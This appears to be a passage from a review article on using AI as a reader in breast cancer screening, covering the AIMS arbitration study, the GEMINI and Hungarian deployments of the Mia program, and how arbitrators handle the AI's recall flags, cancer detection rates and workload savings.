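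1. In the human arm, they used the original decisions of the first and second readers.
2. In the AI arm, they kept the first reader's original decision and replaced the second reader's with the AI's.
3. In both arms, they applied each service's own rule for arbitration. One service arbitrated only disagreements, and the other arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall.
4. Pairs drawn from 22 experienced readers then arbitrated the 8,732 resulting cases, 3,449 from the human arm and 5,283 from the AI arm.

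The arbitrators first looked at the mammogram and any earlier ones. They then saw the first reader's notes together with either the second reader's notes or the AI's marks, which were boxes around suspicious areas, with no score. No patient was waiting for the result, and only one arbitrator had used AI before.

The counts of cancers in this table come from the published percentages. "Before" means that at least one reader had flagged the woman.

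| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers originally found at screening (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Cancers found at the next screen (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All cancers (723) | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |
| Healthy women flagged | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 0.7 points lower to 3.2 points higher with AI). Specificity was 96.8% in the AI arm and 96.5% in the human arm. On both measures, the AI arm met the researchers' criterion for non-inferiority, which allowed it to be up to 5 percentage points worse.

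That margin was very generous for specificity. A fall of 5 percentage points would have meant over 2,200 more false alarms and more than doubled the number of women recalled. Warren and colleagues accept that they could have set a stricter margin, but the actual result was far from the limit.

The study therefore supports replacing the second reader with AI to save work, but not to find cancers earlier. Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 124 interval and next-round cancers, compared with 51 in the human arm. Arbitrators kept only 31 of the AI arm's flags, compared with 21 of the human arm's.

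### How arbitration can undo an independent catch

In the AI arm, the first reader and the AI could not copy each other's mistakes. But when the AI alone flags a cancer, the woman is recalled only if the arbitrators agree. The number of extra cancers found is therefore the number that the first reader missed, times the share of those that the AI flags, times the share of those flags that the arbitrators uphold. If the arbitrators reject most of these flags, most of the benefit is lost, however independent the first two readings are.

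Arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly recalled a woman with cancer. Of these, 52 were cancers that doctors found at the next screen, 28 were interval cancers and 13 were cancers that the original readers had found. The AI's marks help to explain why the arbitrators were not convinced. Among the 84 women for whom experts had recorded the cancer's position, the AI had marked:

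- only the cancer in 24 cases
- the cancer and something else in 20
- one cancer but not another in four
- only the wrong place in 36

Where the mark was in the wrong place, the arbitrators may have been right to reject it, even though the woman had cancer. So 93 is probably too high a count of the cancers they could reasonably have caught. Further tests might also have found nothing in some of the women whose cancer appeared up to three years later.

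Earlier mammograms were another reason arbitrators overruled the AI. About three-quarters of the 93 women had one, compared with about half of all the women in the AI arm's arbitrations. Arbitrators could use these images, which the AI did not, to see that a suspicious area had looked the same three years before. A lack of change is usually a good reason to dismiss the area, but a slow-growing cancer may also change little.

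The arbitrators do not seem to have been good at recognising which of the AI arm's more difficult flags were right. At the service that arbitrated every recall, they upheld 15 of 63 flags (24%) on interval and next-round cancers, about the same proportion as for healthy women. These cancers were a hard test, because the ones easiest to recognise had mostly been found at the original screening. The arbitrators upheld over 90% of the flags on cancers found at that screening.

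Most arbitrators had limited trust in the tool. Of the 21 who answered a survey at the end, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" its information, the second-lowest of five options. One did not trust it at all, four trusted it moderately and one trusted it a lot. Twelve complained that it flagged too many calcifications, and twelve thought it unreliable when earlier images were available.

The survey cannot show whether the arbitrators overruled correct flags because they distrusted the AI, or distrusted it because so many of its flags looked wrong. Their caution was understandable, since only 7% of all arbitrated cases involved cancer. A reader who dismisses a flag also cannot know at the time that the woman will return with cancer two years later. Warren and colleagues suggest giving readers feedback on such outcomes, which seems more useful than encouraging them to trust the AI.

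### Why screening still needs arbitration

Without arbitration, recalling every woman flagged by either the first reader or the AI would have meant recalling nearly 13% of the women in this study, instead of 3.9%. This would have flagged 117 more cancers but also caused about 3,900 more false alarms, or 33 for each additional cancer. Arbitrators correctly overruled the AI for 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged for recall.

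The number of false alarms can also change when a service installs new equipment. In the first AIMS study, researchers ran the AI silently at 12 London sites, without affecting anyone's care. They had set its threshold using mammograms from about 2016. On the 2023 images, it flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, two to three times the rate of the first human readers. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. In a live service, the initial setting would have sent arbitrators a large number of false alarms and might have led them to dismiss the AI's flags.

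Extra arbitration also offsets some of the time that the AI saves. Humans did 46% fewer initial readings in the AI arm, after allowing for the women whose mammograms the AI could not process, but arbitrations rose by 53% overall. The increase was 142% at the service that arbitrated only disagreements and 22% at the other, where arbitrators already saw every recall.

Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 36% at the first service and 44% at the second, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. Recalculating from their published counts with the same assumption gives only 33% and 34%. These lower figures are also closer to the 32% saving that the first AIMS study estimated across five services, again with the same assumption.

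### What simulations assumed about arbitrators

Before these reader studies, most researchers had to guess what arbitrators would do with an AI's decision. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma et al., 2023) used the historical arbitration decision if there was one, and otherwise the second reader's decision, which in those cases always matched the first reader's.

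This method cannot count a cancer as detected by the AI if both human readers had passed it without arbitration. When the AI flags such a case, the simulation uses the second reader's recorded decision, which was not to recall the woman. Counting every AI flag as a detection errs in the other direction, because it assumes that arbitrators uphold them all. Arbitrators in the AIMS study upheld some of the flags, but so few that assuming they upheld none was closer to the truth for interval and next-round cancers.

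Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction for population mammographic screening*, used past mammograms from the Australian state of Victoria to simulate five ways of including AI, and tried to allow for people's reactions to it. The two best options used AI as a second reader or as a filter for cases in which it was highly confident. They raised sensitivity by 1.9–2.5%, reduced human readings by 48–80.7%, and reduced the number of women called back for assessment by 4.6–10.9%.

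The team then simulated automation bias. The bias improved results when one person read the mammogram but worsened them when several people did. If the AI is more accurate than a typical reader, a lone reader who follows it more often will make fewer mistakes. In a group, the AI's errors can mislead several readers at once, like the two aided readers in the earlier invented example.

The simulation shows what would happen if readers leaned towards the AI, but it doesn't test whether they would. In London, arbitrators judging difficult cancers mainly erred in almost the opposite way, by rejecting most of the AI's correct flags. Second readers in Strasbourg also dismissed an AI's correct marks more readily than a colleague's. Yet the Nottingham and Stockholm readers missed more cancers after seeing an AI's output. These results are compatible if readers accept the output more easily when the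 AI finds nothing than when it flags a possible cancer. A simulation that includes only one kind of reaction could therefore give the wrong numbers for both cancers found and false alarms.

### GEMINI: a panel for cases that only the AI would recall

The third British study, GEMINI, kept both human readers and added the AI after them. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes how the screening service in Aberdeen used a program called Mia during 2023. Unlike the AIMS arbitrators, the people in GEMINI were making decisions about real patients.

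Neither the two ordinary readers nor the arbitrator could see the AI's decision. If their final decision was not to recall a woman but the AI had flagged her for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed the case with the AI's marks visible. They were instructed to recall women with subtle changes as well as those with clearly suspicious ones.

For 1,345 of the 10,889 women, only the AI recommended recall. The panel recalled 55 of them, and 11, or one in five, had cancer, about the same proportion as among the service's other recalls. Ordinary reading had found 106 cancers, so the review increased detection by 10.4%. It also increased recalls by 11.3% and the number of readings by 6%.

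This arrangement protects the first stage well, because a reader who is about to recall someone does not see the AI's decision and so cannot be reassured by it. The AI can also catch a cancer that ordinary arbitration missed. Four of the 11 women had already been through arbitration, so the arbitrator had apparently overruled a human reader who was right.

The panel's own review is not independent, however, because it sees only cases in which the human readers decided against recall and the AI disagreed, and its members know this. They spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of cases. When they decided not to recall a woman, the most common reason (54%) was that an earlier mammogram looked much the same. They may have been right nearly every time, but nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 women they did not recall will develop an interval cancer. GEMINI had no such follow-up for its live decisions.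 The AIMS arbitration study did have it, but its decisions were not live.

GEMINI's most widely quoted figure, a workload reduction of up to 31%, comes partly from a simulation. In the simulated part, the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader that a woman did not need recall. The researchers then added the results of the real panel. This combination would still have detected all 11 extra cancers, and it would have lowered the recall rate by 0.8% by removing some false alarms from second readers.

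The 31% saving is also based on one person reviewing each of the AI's extra flags. With two people the saving is 25%, and with three it is 19%. Since the real panel had two or three members, the lower figures are better estimates. De Vries and colleagues point out that a simulation cannot show how people would change their behaviour, for example if first readers began to rely on the AI to catch their mistakes.

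Technical problems reduced the number of women in the study. A software error kept 4,992 women's images from reaching the AI, but their recall and cancer rates were similar to the other women's. The AI could not process another 1,260 examinations. The benefits across a whole service would therefore be somewhat smaller than 10.4%.

### The same arrangement in Hungary

A Hungarian screening provider had already used an earlier version of Mia in the same way. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes two pilots followed by routine use at four sites from July 2022. As in Aberdeen, the ordinary readers could not see the AI's decision. In routine use, one experienced radiologist reviewed each case that only the AI had flagged.

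| | Aberdeen | Hungary, routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 10,889 | 15,953 |
| Cancers found by ordinary reading | 106 | 238 |
| Women flagged only by the AI | 1,345 (12.4%) | 1,186 (7.4%) |
| Recalled after review | 55 | 48 |
| Extra cancers found | 11 | 11 |
| Increase in cancers found | 10.4% | 4.6% |
| Increase in women recalled | 11.3% | 3.9% |

The relative gain may have been smaller in Hungary because its ordinary readers recalled 7.7% of women, compared with 4.5% in Aberdeen, and so perhaps left fewer visible cancers for the AI to find. The AI's threshold for flagging cases may also have contributed. In the larger Hungarian pilot, the AI flagged 11.2% of women and the review increased detection by 10%. The provider then chose a stricter setting to reduce the workload. But three radiologists reviewed every flagged case in that pilot, so the lower threshold may not be the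 only reason for its better result.

Both teams calculated the effect of an even stricter setting. In Hungary, it would have cut the reviews from 1,186 to 457 and still found ten of the 11 extra cancers. In Aberdeen, it would have cut them from 1,345 to 896 and also missed one cancer. A service with few senior readers might reasonably accept that loss, especially if a shorter list of flags made the panel take each one more seriously.

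Both studies tested a product of Kheiron Medical Technologies, which employed some of each study's authors, so they are not separate evidence about AI in general. The Hungarian follow-up lasted only two to nine months, and neither study can show whether the extra detections will reduce interval cancers or include some cancers that would never have caused harm.

### Keeping more of the AI's correct flags

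To help arbitrators recognise a correct flag, Warren and colleagues propose that the AI use earlier mammograms, show how confident it is in each mark, identify the type of abnormality and produce fewer unnecessary marks. Using earlier mammograms looks the most promising, because it would address the Aberdeen panel's most common reason for dismissing a flag. Confidence scores are less certain to help, though the Nottingham experiment was a poor test of them for this purpose, because the cancers that readers missed there were ones the AI had not flagged.

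Another option is to recall a woman without arbitration when the AI's confidence is extremely high. This would preserve the AI's independent decision where it is most likely to be right, but no one could then stop an obvious false alarm. Less drastically, some women who are not recalled after arbitration could be offered their next mammogram early or a different kind of scan. That might help in cases like the 52 cancers where arbitrators overruled the AI and doctors found the disease only at the next screen, usually about three years later.

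British services cannot yet adopt any of these arrangements as routine. National rules require two human readers, and the UK National Screening Committee does not currently recommend AI for breast screening, as de Vries points out in Rigley's *AI spots breast cancer too small for doctors to see*. The EDITH trial, which has begun recruiting, should provide better evidence. According to LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, the trial's researchers have tested four AI systems for accuracy, and NHS staff will make all the clinical decisions. If the researchers record every AI flag that staff overrule and follow those women to their next screen, they could measure in real patients what the London study could only measure on old mammograms.
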